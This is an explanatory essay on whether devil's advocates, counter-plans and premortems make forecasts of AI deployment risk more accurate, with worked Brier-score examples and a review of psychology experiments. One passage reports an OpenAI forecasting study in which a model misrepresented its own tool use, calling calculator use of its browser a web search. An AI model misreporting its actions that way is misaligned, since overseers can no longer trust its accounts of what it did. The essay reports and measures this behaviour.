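# Do assigned pessimists and scenarios improve forecasts of the risks of deploying AI?

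## What a risk estimate is and what would count as improving it

Deployment risk assessment means judging, before or during the release of an AI system, how likely the system is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. A company that signs it estimates the probability and severity of each "systemic" (roughly, large-scale) risk, and proceeds with a release only if it finds the risks acceptable. It may express the estimate as a number or as a word such as "moderate". It must also leave a safety margin for the weaknesses of its own assessment, and the code gives the past accuracy of similar assessments as an example of what to consider. A company can know that accuracy only if someone can check its earlier estimates against events,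 and an estimate of "moderate" is hard to check.

Suppose a developer plans to release a new language model next month. Someone on its staff must estimate the probability that the model will cause a serious incident in its first year of use, say 10%, and the release depends on that estimate. The developer has already defined what counts as a serious incident, so that everyone can agree a year later on whether one happened.

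Such an estimate may be too low because the staff want to release the system, share the same assumptions, or have pictured only one future. Two kinds of method aim to correct this. One assigns a person, a team or a language model to argue that things will go wrong, as devil's advocates and red teams do. The other has forecasters describe several possible futures, usually a base, an optimistic and a pessimistic case, before they settle on an estimate. Most of the evidence on both comes from outside AI, and studies can be compared only if they use the same measure of success.

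### Scoring a probability

If the developer gives an incident a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast was not necessarily bad, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Judging a forecaster requires many forecasts, which can be checked separately for calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. A forecaster discriminates well if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not.

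Suppose a forecaster knows that three releases in ten cause incidents, knows nothing else, and says 30% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell a dangerous release from a safe one. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Philip Tetlock's study of expert predictions over almost 20 years, calls such a forecaster a "fence sitter". Brier (1950) made a similar point about meteorology in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not prove that the forecasts are useful, because one must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 100%.

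Brier's paper introduced what is now called the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no event, the score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Averaging over all forecasts gives a number between 0 and 1, and lower is better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Brier's own version adds the squared gaps for both answers, such as "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and every yes-or-no score is exactly twice as large. Some tournaments keep that scale. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes its use in the tournament in which the Good Judgment Project competed. A score of 0.30 on the 0-to-2 scale is therefore 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is easy to miss when comparing studies.

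A forecaster cannot expect to improve her score by stating a probability she doesn't believe. If she believes that the chance of an incident is 30% and states q instead, her expected score is 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q². That simplifies to (q − 0.3)² + 0.21, which is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.3. Statisticians call scoring rules with this feature "proper". This matters for assigned pessimists because a person whose job is to argue the pessimistic side may state a higher number than the one she believes, and the score for that number then reflects the role she played and perhaps little of her judgment.

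### Ten deployments

Suppose the developer makes ten releases and three of them cause a serious incident. A forecaster gave each release a 10% chance of causing one. Her squared gap is 0.81 for each of the three releases that did and 0.01 for each of the other seven. The total is 2.50, so her Brier score, the average over the ten releases, is 0.25.

Suppose a pessimist raises the forecast for each of the same ten releases to 30%. The squared gaps become 0.49 for the three releases that fail and 0.09 for the other seven, and the score falls to 0.21. A second pessimist raises every forecast to 60% and scores 0.30, which is worse than the original forecaster's score. A critic instead examines the releases one at a time, gives 60% to the three that later fail, leaves the other seven at 10%, and scores 0.055.

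Splitting the score into parts shows where these differences come from. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, write the average score as miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on how often the event happens, so here it is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, for everyone.

| Forecasts for the ten releases | Brier score | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) | Released if the limit is 20% | Incidents among those released |
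|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for all | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 30% for all | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% for all | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% for the three that fail, 10% for the rest | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.21 | 7 | 0 |

Both pessimists made a uniform shift, meaning they moved all forecasts by about the same amount. A uniform shift can improve or worsen calibration, depending on where the forecasts started and how far they move. In this example, any blanket figure between 10% and 50% beats the original 10%, and anything above 50% is worse. But no uniform shift can improve discrimination. One way to measure discrimination is to slide a cutoff from 0 to 100% and record, at each point, the shares of real incidents and of harmless releases with forecasts above it. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that the resulting curve stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the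 forecasts. For example, adding 20 points to forecasts of 5%, 10% and 30% keeps them in the same order.

The critic made a differential shift, which moves forecasts more for the cases that turn out badly. Her discrimination is perfect because she gave every release that failed a higher probability of failure than any release that didn't. Her miscalibration is slightly larger than the original forecaster's, 0.055 against 0.04, because the releases she put at 60% all failed and none of those she put at 10% did. Her forecasts were too cautious in both directions, but this added little to her error.

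The example assumes that the critic picks the right three releases. If she had raised three releases at random to 60%, her score would have averaged 0.265, slightly worse than leaving the forecasts alone. If she had picked three harmless ones, it would have been 0.355, the worst of all. Vigorous criticism of particular cases improves the forecasts only if the critic knows something about those cases.

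This makes a simple before-and-after comparison hard to interpret. If a group's average forecast of failure rises after a devil's advocate has spoken, the forecasts may have risen equally for all releases, more for the riskier ones, or more for the safer ones. Even an improved Brier score doesn't show which of these happened, since the 30% pessimist improved the score without knowing anything about any single release. A developer whose record shows that its forecasts run 20 points low can add the 20 points without a pessimist. An assigned pessimist should therefore be compared with that simple correction, which requires an experiment with both forecasts and outcomes for many separate cases.

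Ten cases are also too few to judge calibration. If every release carried an independent 10% chance of an incident, three or more releases in ten would still have incidents about 7% of the time, and the original forecaster would look miscalibrated through bad luck.

### From the forecast to the release

Suppose the developer blocks any release with a forecast above 20%. If every forecast is 10%, it releases all ten models and has three incidents. With either the 30% or the 60% pessimist's forecasts, it releases nothing, which avoids the three incidents but gives up seven harmless products. The two pessimists' scores differ by 0.09, but the developer makes the same decisions with either. With the critic's forecasts, it blocks the three models that would cause incidents and releases the other seven.

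Whether shipping nothing is better than shipping everything depends on how bad a needless block is compared with a missed incident. According to Dimitriadis and colleagues, a cutoff of t fits when a false alarm is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a missed event. A 20% limit therefore suits a developer that regards one missed incident as four times as bad as one needless block. If a needless block counts as one unit of loss, this developer loses 12 units by using the original forecaster, 7 by using either pessimist, and none by using the critic. The 60% pessimist has a worse Brier score than the original forecaster but leads to better decisions.

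In weather forecasting, Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) distinguishes a forecast's "quality", which is how well it matches observations, from its "value", which is the benefit decision makers get from it. The verification guide published by the Centre for Australian Weather and Climate Research (CAWCR) says that deliberately overforecasting a rare event, such as fog at an airport, may be justified when a miss would have serious consequences, although scores based on squared errors penalize such forecasts heavily. The guide also gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is very accurate but worth almost nothing to anyone.

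Another problem with blanket pessimism is that a blocked release leaves no outcome to score. A developer who releases nothing on the pessimist's advice never learns that seven of the ten models would have been harmless, so the pessimist's 60% estimate carries into the next round untested. It would be better for forecasters to state the probability they believe and for the developer to set a low limit on the risk it will accept, because the caution is then visible and the forecasts can still be corrected.

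### Four meanings of "improve"

A claim that a method improves risk assessment may mean that people find more hazards, or that their calibration, discrimination or decisions improve. The ten deployments show that most of these can improve separately. The 30% pessimist improved calibration and left discrimination at zero. The critic improved discrimination but made calibration slightly worse. The 60% pessimist improved decisions, given the developer's costs, but made calibration worse. A forecaster who moved from 10% to 18% on every release would improve her Brier score to about 0.22 without changing any decisions.

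Finding more hazards is the easiest of the four to demonstrate, because the items on a list can be counted immediately, but it is also the furthest from a better estimate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a recent OpenAI study, shows the difference between the two. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had the new model rewrite that model's reply without seeing it. Automated graders measured how often the new model misbehaved, and this rate served as the forecast. After release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and froze the forecasts before looking at the production data, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

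One of the 20 was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers concluded afterwards that an audit of simulated conversations would have exposed it before that model's release. By GPT-5.4 it was on the list and had its own grader. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate in use was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If OpenAI had set a ceiling of, for example, 10 per 100,000, it would have released the model based on the forecast and then found that the actual rate exceeded the ceiling. An underestimate of that size could also place a behaviour much lower in the ranking a developer uses to decide which problems to work on.

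Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that did not respond as they do in production. Reproducing the conditions under which a model misuses its browser takes different work from knowing that it may do so.

The method did better overall than in this one category. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and actual rates correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), which is a good result for telling common misbehaviours from rare ones. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They beat that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories,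 and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially. The researchers separately test whether the list missed anything important, whether the forecasts got the direction right, and how close the rates were. This is sensible, but even together the three tests don't show whether anyone made a better decision about release.

These rates are also for fairly common misbehaviour, with more than a million conversations in which to count it. The serious incident in the developer's question is a rarer sort of event. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and OpenAI still considers adversarial evaluations, red-teaming and targeted analysis necessary for such rare failures. The Brier score is not much help with rare events either.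 Forecasts of 0.1% and 1% differ tenfold, but they score 0.998 and 0.980 if the incident happens, and both score practically zero if it does not. The logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, separates them more sharply (6.9 against 4.6 if the incident happens). But it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said zero and was wrong, which the economist Reinhard Selten, quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, considered an unacceptable value judgment.

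## Devil's advocates and whether they must mean what they say

In 1587 the Catholic Church began assigning someone to argue against every candidate for sainthood. This "devil's advocate" might claim that all of a candidate's miracles were fraudulent, whatever he privately believed. He served as a counterweight because most of the people deciding, including the Pope, tended to favour the candidate. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts this history in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

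An AI developer's staff may similarly lean towards a release, and a manager can ask a colleague to argue against it. The manager is then assuming that an argument affects listeners the same way whether or not the speaker believes it. Psychologists have tested both that assumption and whether such critics help at all.

### How the methods work

The usual alternative to a critic is expert advice alone. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, Schwenk (1984) describes this "expert approach", in which staff experts analyse a problem and managers base their decision on the resulting proposal. If the developer's analyst puts the chance of a serious incident at 10%, the managers have only that estimate and the analyst's reasons for it.

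A devil's advocate criticises a plan or forecast but doesn't have to propose anything. She might point out that the analyst tested the model's safety filter only in English, without giving her own estimate of the chance of an incident. Chanin and Shapiro (1982) used a four-step version of devil's advocacy in *Comparison of Problem-Solving Technologies*, modelled on work by the management researcher Richard Mason. A group draws up a plan or forecast, presents it at a meeting, listens to a critique, and writes a final version.

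In dialectical inquiry, which Mason introduced in 1969, someone identifies the assumptions behind the original plan, replaces them with opposite ones, and builds a full rival plan from the same data. The two sides debate in front of the managers, who decide which assumptions to accept and base the final plan on them. Suppose the 10% estimate assumes that customers will mostly use the model for office writing and that the filter will stop most dangerous requests. The counter-assessment would use the same test results but assume that customers will connect the model to their own software and that some users will get past the filter. Its estimate might be 50%.

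A counter-plan therefore gives the managers a second estimate, which may help or hurt depending on how close it is to the truth. Suppose they average the two estimates and move from 10% to 30%. Their expected Brier score improves if the true chance of an incident is above 20% and worsens if it is below. A devil's advocate who only criticises leaves the managers to decide how far to move. This makes them less likely to drift towards a bad counter-estimate, but it also gives them less information.

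### Experiments on prediction

In many studies of these methods, people solve a business case, and no later event shows whether their answer was right. In the late 1970s Richard Cosier and his colleagues used a task whose correct answer the experimenter knew, so they could measure accuracy directly.

In multiple-cue probability learning, a participant repeatedly predicts a number from several imperfect cues. Holzworth (1999), in *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies*, explains that the cues differ in how closely they relate to the number, and that the experimenter may reveal the correct value after each trial. In a 1965 experiment that Holzworth summarises, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people three cues and 200 trials. The best strategy put weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 on the cues. The participants' weights were about 0.41, 0.33 and 0.21, so they relied too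 little on the best cue and too much on the worst. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.73 with the true values, although 0.83 was attainable.

In Cosier's version, participants predicted companies' price-earnings ratios (share price divided by earnings per share) from three other financial ratios, which compared short-term assets with short-term debts, measured how quickly a company sold its inventory, and compared debt with shareholders' equity. In a task like this, an expert might recommend relying mainly on the debt-to-equity ratio. A devil's advocate would explain why that could be a mistake, and someone offering a counter-plan would recommend relying mainly on something else.

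Cosier (1978) compared three such aids in *The Effects of Three Potential Aids for Making Strategic Decisions on Prediction Accuracy*. Schwenk and Cosier (1980) also measured prediction performance, in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*. According to Chanin and Shapiro, dialectical inquiry did worse than devil's advocacy and expert advice in the experiments by Cosier's group, or at best equally well. Chanin and Shapiro preferred a dialectical approach and disputed these findings.

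However, devil's advocacy did not consistently outperform dialectical inquiry. Cosier (1980), in *Inquiry Method, Goal Difficulty, and Context Effects on Performance*, found no significant difference between them across three decision contexts, although the context appeared to matter when people used dialectical inquiry. That would make sense if a counter-plan helps only when its assumptions suit the case. In a 1982 experiment by Schwenk, the benefit of the methods depended on the participant's tolerance of ambiguity, or comfort with unclear or conflicting information. A developer therefore can't assume that the average result will apply to its own analyst.

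These experiments are closer to risk assessment than most research on assigned critics, but participants predicted quantities, not probabilities, so the experiments did not measure calibration. Researchers who use the task often measure success by the correlation between predictions and true values. A uniform shift in the predictions changes neither that correlation nor discrimination.

Participants in cue-learning tasks also get far more practice than a developer does. In another 1965 experiment in Holzworth's bibliography, 29 nurses predicted a number from three cues and learned the correct answer after each of 200 trials. Halfway through, the experimenters swapped the weights of the best and worst cues, and the nurses needed more than 40 further trials to rank the cues correctly again. A developer whose new model fails in different ways from the old one won't have 40 releases to learn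 the new pattern.

Useful criticism may also require knowledge that a devil's advocate lacks. Todd and Hammond (1965) gave 72 undergraduates different kinds of feedback. Showing students how much they relied on each cue and how much they should have relied on it helped more than telling them the correct answers, and giving them both was no better than the comparison alone. The experimenters could make this comparison because they knew how much weight each cue should get. A devil's advocate can tell an analyst that she trusts the filter tests too much, but usually has no record showing how much weight to give them.

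### Objections to the prediction task

Cosier's results started a dispute about whether he had tested the methods fairly. In *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, Schweiger and Finger (1984) noted that much of the research comparing the two methods used the cue-learning task and had produced equivocal results. Their own experiment suggested that the order in which people received the material could affect the results. For example, if participants always read the counter-plan last, an apparent effect of dialectical inquiry may come from that order. They concluded that there were serious questions about how experimenters had implemented both methods.

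The task also gives a critic little to uncover. Mason wanted to expose assumptions that managers hadn't noticed they were making, but a participant who receives three financial ratios and a piece of advice has few hidden assumptions. The task may therefore not have been a fair test of dialectical inquiry, though that isn't evidence that the method improves forecasts.

Chanin and Shapiro thought controlled laboratory settings were unsuitable for comparing the methods, so they used a business game. They had 200 students form 51 teams, each of which made 12 quarterly decisions for a simulated manufacturer. In the dialectical teams, three "vice presidents" wrote conflicting plans from the same data, debated them, and then agreed on joint assumptions and a joint plan. Other teams used devil's advocacy, and a control group organised its discussions however it liked.

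Chanin and Shapiro found no consistent difference across all their measures between the dialectical and devil's advocacy teams, or between the devil's advocacy and control teams. On individual measures, the dialectical teams sold more than the devil's advocacy teams (635,000 units against 599,000) and earned a higher return on investment than the control teams (14.4% against 12.2%). The devil's advocacy teams made an average profit of $808,000, against $438,000 for the control teams.

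The comparison with the control group is also hard to interpret. The researchers assigned methods to whole classes, two per method, so differences between the classes could look like differences between the methods. They organized the teams that used a conflict method into formal departments and gave the control teams a looser structure, so the higher profits could have come from the clearer division of work.

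### Better decisions by groups

Other researchers studied groups that discussed a problem and made a recommendation. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with consensus, in which a group talks until it agrees. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, cites their experiment as evidence that both conflict methods can improve decisions. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that groups considered more solutions to a case problem, and chose a better one, with a devil's advocate than with dialectical inquiry or expert advice.

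In 1990 Schwenk pooled the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis. He found that devil's advocacy beat plain expert advice, but neither devil's advocacy nor dialectical inquiry reliably beat the other. This is the best general evidence for assigning a critic, although it compares the critic with an expert whose advice nobody challenges rather than with a simple correction for past errors.

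Fjermestad reviewed the 52 studies since Mason's and found that case and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry, while experiments favoured devil's advocacy. Participants in the field studies were managers working on their own company's strategy, and those in the experiments were mostly students. Managers may have more assumptions worth exposing. But a case study usually has no comparison group, so a company pleased with its new strategy can't tell whether ordinary discussion would have produced the same one.

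The quality of recommendations in these group studies also differs from forecast accuracy. If a case has no later outcome, someone must grade the recommendations or decide in advance which one is right. A group can write an excellent plan for handling incidents after a release and still badly misjudge how likely an incident is.

### Assigned and authentic dissent

The Church abolished the traditional office of devil's advocate in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, to argue against her, but it decided that his argument was irrelevant. Hitchens was an authentic dissenter, meaning he held the view he argued for. Nemeth believes this matters more than the quality of the arguments. She and her students tested this in two experiments by keeping the arguments the same and changing only whether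 the critic had been assigned to disagree.

In the first, which began in 1998, four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They chose compensation from eight bands, each $75,000 wide except the open-ended top one. Nemeth knew from earlier tests that participants would prefer a low figure, and all of them chose less than $150,000. Each participant then received prewritten messages that appeared to come from the other three. Two of the three always agreed with her. The third also agreed in one version, and in the other two he argued for high compensation, either as his own opinion or because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

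Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of the messages or the case file, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their original position than the first group did. Nemeth concludes that the devil's advocate led people to convince themselves they had been right all along.

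That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. A devil's advocate left people more one-sided than an authentic dissenter did, but they could still have been less one-sided than people who heard no objection. There was also no correct amount of compensation against which to judge people's accuracy. The analyst in the earlier example could write a balanced list of reasons for and against release and leave her forecast at 10%, and the list alone wouldn't show whether that forecast was good.

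The second experiment, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether people had discounted the devil's advocate because they did not know what the advocate really thought. It compared an authentic dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to disagree with the assigned position, one known to agree with it, and one whose views were unknown. Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. The dissenter was an accomplice of the experimenters and typed the same script each time. Afterwards, participants suggested as many solutions as they could, and the researchers counted and rated the solutions.

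Participants who faced the authentic dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who faced any of the advocates. The three kinds of advocate did not differ significantly from one another. The most informative comparison is between the authentic dissenter and the advocate known to agree with her assigned position. Both used the same words to argue for something the group knew they believed. The benefit disappeared simply because the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue her position.

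### Why an assignment might weaken an objection

One possible reason is that a voluntary objection is evidence of danger even before anyone hears the reasons for it. Suppose the developer considers 1,000 releases, of which 100 are dangerous, and a well-informed colleague objects to 60 of the dangerous releases and 135 of the 900 harmless ones. Her objection raises the chance that a release is dangerous from 10% to about 31% (60 out of 195), and her silence lowers it to about 5% (40 out of 805).

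An assigned advocate objects to all 1,000 releases, so the managers can learn only from what she says, not from the fact that she objects. If they raise their forecast by the same amount each time, they only shift all their forecasts uniformly. The assignment still helps if it makes her look for evidence she would otherwise have missed, or gives her time to look.

This reasoning doesn't fully explain the 2001 experiment. Participants who knew the advocate agreed with her assigned position had the same information about her beliefs as those who heard the authentic dissenter, so they should have taken her equally seriously. Nemeth suggests people treat a role-player differently because they know she is acting and that nothing they say will change her position. They may also admire the courage of someone who disagrees without being asked. If so, part of the effect of dissent is social, and telling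 the group that its devil's advocate is sincere won't restore that part.

### What groups look for and what they find

Nemeth's participants typed at computers and read scripted messages. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied real disagreement among 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They first found out which option each person preferred, then formed groups of three in which either everyone preferred the same option or one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and others did not.

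The experiment measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they already preferred. Genuine disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy. Confidence was an important part of the explanation, which suggests that disagreement makes a group less sure of itself and more willing to look at evidence against its preferred option. The bias matters before a release because the developer chooses which tests to run. A team that expects the filter to work may test it mainly on requests it already handles well. But better tests improve the forecast only if the team changes its estimate by the right amount, and participants in the experiment weren't asked for estimates.

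Some of the same researchers later ran an experiment in which the problem did have a correct answer. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) used a hidden profile, a problem in which each member of a group knows something the others don't and the group can find the best option only by combining what its members know. In the developer's case, three colleagues might each think the release safe if one knows only that the filter is weak in Portuguese, another only that the largest customer is Brazilian, and the third only that this customer plans to let the model send emails unsupervised.

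Groups are bad at problems where the relevant information is divided among their members. In the original experiment, by Stasser and Titus in 1985, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when it was divided. People tend to discuss what they all already know and to mention facts that support their own preference. They may also settle on a choice by comparing preferences before anyone has brought up the facts that matter.

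In the 2006 experiment, 135 groups of three made a hiring decision with four options. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong choice hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members began with different choices found it significantly more often, even when every member started out wrong, and they did better still if one member had preferred the right option from the start. It made no difference whether one person disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other. The researchers attribute most of the benefit to more intense discussion, and some of it to a less biased exchange of information.

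This result, which rests on a measure of accuracy, supports Nemeth's claim that a dissenter can be useful without being right. But disagreement helped these groups put together facts they already had, and the benefit is likely to end when a group lacks the facts it needs. If nobody at the developer knows that the filter fails in Portuguese, disagreement can reveal the weakness only if it leads someone to run the test. Earlier results with hidden profiles were mixed. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by giving members information that favoured different wrong options. Of those groups, 12% found the best option, compared with 24% of groups whose information all favoured the same wrong one.

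A devil's advocate can help with hidden profiles too. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment on team decisions, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal friction ("affective" conflict), which can make a decision harder to carry out. The advantage may shrink when the important facts are harder to uncover. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry give a discussion more structure, which might itself improve a group's decisions, apart from any effect of dissent.

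### The case for assigning someone anyway

Managers cannot order an employee to disagree sincerely. Nemeth had an accomplice play the authentic dissenter, and Schulz-Hardt's team could group people by what they already believed. But when everyone at the developer expects a release to go well, it can only assign a critic or go without one. Schwenk's meta-analysis is more relevant to that choice than Nemeth's experiments, and its results favour assigning a critic.

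Assigning the role can also protect the person who takes it. An employee who argues against a release that her manager wants may damage her career. Clearer Moves' *Structured Dissent*, an unsigned guide to running group discussions, argues that an assigned advocate avoids this risk because everyone expects her to object. Assigning the role also ensures that the group hears an opposing view, even if the first few speakers all favour the release and others would have gone along with them. These are reasonable arguments for having the role, but they don't show that it improves forecasts. If colleagues don't hold the objection against her because it was her job to make it, they may also give it less weight for the same reason.

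Organisations can sometimes use genuine and assigned dissent together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied groups of three that made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two options. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing course when they began with a real disagreement and also had a devil's advocate. A formal role may therefore help bring out an existing disagreement. However, De Dreu and Weingart (2003), reviewing research on conflict in teams, note that the benefits of disagreement disappear quickly as conflict becomes more intense.

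For the developer, this suggests asking everyone for a private forecast before the meeting. If most people say 10% and one says 40%, the person who said 40% should explain why, as her own view. If everyone says 10%, the manager can appoint an advocate, who should be free to argue as strongly as she likes but should keep her own forecast separate from the case she makes. Asking privately again afterwards also shows whether the argument changed anyone's mind, which is hard to tell from a meeting where people may just be agreeing with the manager.

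Even Nemeth makes an exception for one kind of assigned criticism. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she tells Schlitz that after the investment firm Finchwood Capital decides to buy a stock, it requires a memo explaining why the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days to write, and its author has to answer questions about it. Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a real dissenter, because the work forces people to think seriously about how they could be mistaken. When Schlitz asked how the practice had affected the company's performance, Nemeth described its effect on people's thinking but gave no investment results.

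## Premortems and red teams

A forecaster can do the job of Finchwood's memo writer herself by listing reasons why her own estimate could be wrong. Psychologists call this "considering the opposite". In a premortem, a group does this together, while a red team consists of people who had no part in the original judgment. These exercises tend to make people less confident, but fewer researchers have measured whether forecasts also become more accurate.

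### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave paid volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants chose an answer and stated a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. After ten such questions, they answered ten more, but first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, taking about three minutes per question. The researchers had usable answers from 68 people.

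| Measure | Ordinary answers | After listing reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers correct | 62.9% | 66.9% |
| Average stated probability | 72.0% | 69.7% |
| Overconfidence (the gap between the two) | 9.1 points | 2.8 points |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.246 | 0.209 |
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.009 | 0.018 |

The improvements in overconfidence, calibration and Brier score were statistically significant, but the increases in correct answers and discrimination were not, so either could be due to chance.

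Listing reasons also improved the forecasts more than a simple correction would have. Subtracting 9.1 points from every ordinary forecast would have removed the average overconfidence but lowered the Brier score only to about 0.238. Even a perfect correction, replacing each stated probability with the actual frequency of correct answers at that level, would have lowered it only to 0.224. The rest of the improvement depends on the two changes that could be due to chance.

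Some overconfidence remained, mostly in answers participants rated at 90% or more. A developer that gives an incident a 10% chance is 90% sure it won't happen, so its estimate falls in the range where the exercise helped least.

In a second experiment, 200 volunteers chose an answer and then wrote one reason supporting it, one reason contradicting it, or one of each. Writing a supporting reason changed almost nothing, presumably because people think of such reasons anyway. Writing a contradicting reason reduced miscalibration from 0.015 to 0.009, and the researchers concluded that only contradicting reasons help. But miscalibration fell by just as much, from 0.012 to 0.006, among people who wrote one of each, although that change was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports asking for objections but is only weak evidence for leaving out supporting reasons. People also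 found objections hard to produce, and 11 of the 66 participants told to contradict themselves wrote only or mostly supporting reasons.

*Categorical Confidence* (1983), a report from the research institute where Lichtenstein and Fischhoff worked, offers a less favorable explanation. People asked for objections may simply take the request as a hint that their numbers are too high, without gaining a better sense of how much they know. That would improve an overconfident person's forecasts but worsen those of someone who was already too cautious.

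The benefit may also be smaller when people forecast the results of their own work. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues (2010) asked lawyers how confident they were of achieving their goals in their cases, and asked some of them to explain why they might fall short. Those lawyers were no better calibrated than the others. An analyst estimating the risk of her employer's product is more like these lawyers than like a student answering general-knowledge questions.

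### Asking for too many objections

Asking people for many objections can work less well than asking for a few, at least when they are looking back on an event. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) told students that one side had won a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then asked for either two or ten ways the war could have gone otherwise. Students who listed two said the losing side had had a 45% chance of winning. Those asked for ten put the chance at only 24%, although they had thought of more ways for that side to win. They came up with fewer than seven on average, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many.

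The same thing can happen with forecasts. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked students four weeks before an exam when they would finish studying and how much time they would spend on it, and averaged the two answers into one figure in days. Students who listed nothing beforehand averaged 4.4 days. Students asked a few minutes before the exam what they had done averaged 0.3, so the early forecasts were far too optimistic. Listing three ways to do badly lowered the forecast to 1.1, while listing twelve left it at 4.5. Listing twelve ways to do well lowered it nearly as much as listing three ways to do badly, to 1.4.

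The forecasts were more accurate on average, but the researchers compared different groups of students, so their figures can't show whether the forecasts changed most for the students who would finish late, as better discrimination would require.

A developer that makes its staff list twelve ways each release could fail may therefore reassure those who can think of only six. The right number to ask for depends on who is writing the list. A security engineer who knows the model's filter well may easily find twelve weaknesses, and a list that long should worry her.

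### Averaging two estimates from one person

A forecaster who has found objections to her estimate must still decide how much to change it. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, suggest that she assume her first estimate was wrong, make a second one, and average the two. They call this "dialectical bootstrapping". It works because two estimates based on different knowledge often have different errors, which partly cancel out when one estimate is too high and the other too low.

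Averaging in a second estimate can improve on the first even if the second is less accurate. The second estimate can miss by up to three times as much as the first if it is on the opposite side of the truth, but it has to be closer to the truth if it is on the same side. For example, if the developer's analyst says 10% and the true chance of an incident is 20%, any second estimate between 10% and 50% will produce a better average. If the true chance is 12%, the second estimate has to be between 10% and 18%. A second estimate far from the first is therefore much more likely to help when the first was poor.

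Herzog and Hertwig tested the method on students who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Fifty of them then had to assume that each first estimate was off, think of reasons, decide whether it was too high or too low, and estimate again. Averaging their two estimates reduced their error by 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for students who guessed a second time without the method. About a quarter of those who used the method became less accurate. Averaging each student's first estimate with one from another student reduced the error by 7.1%.

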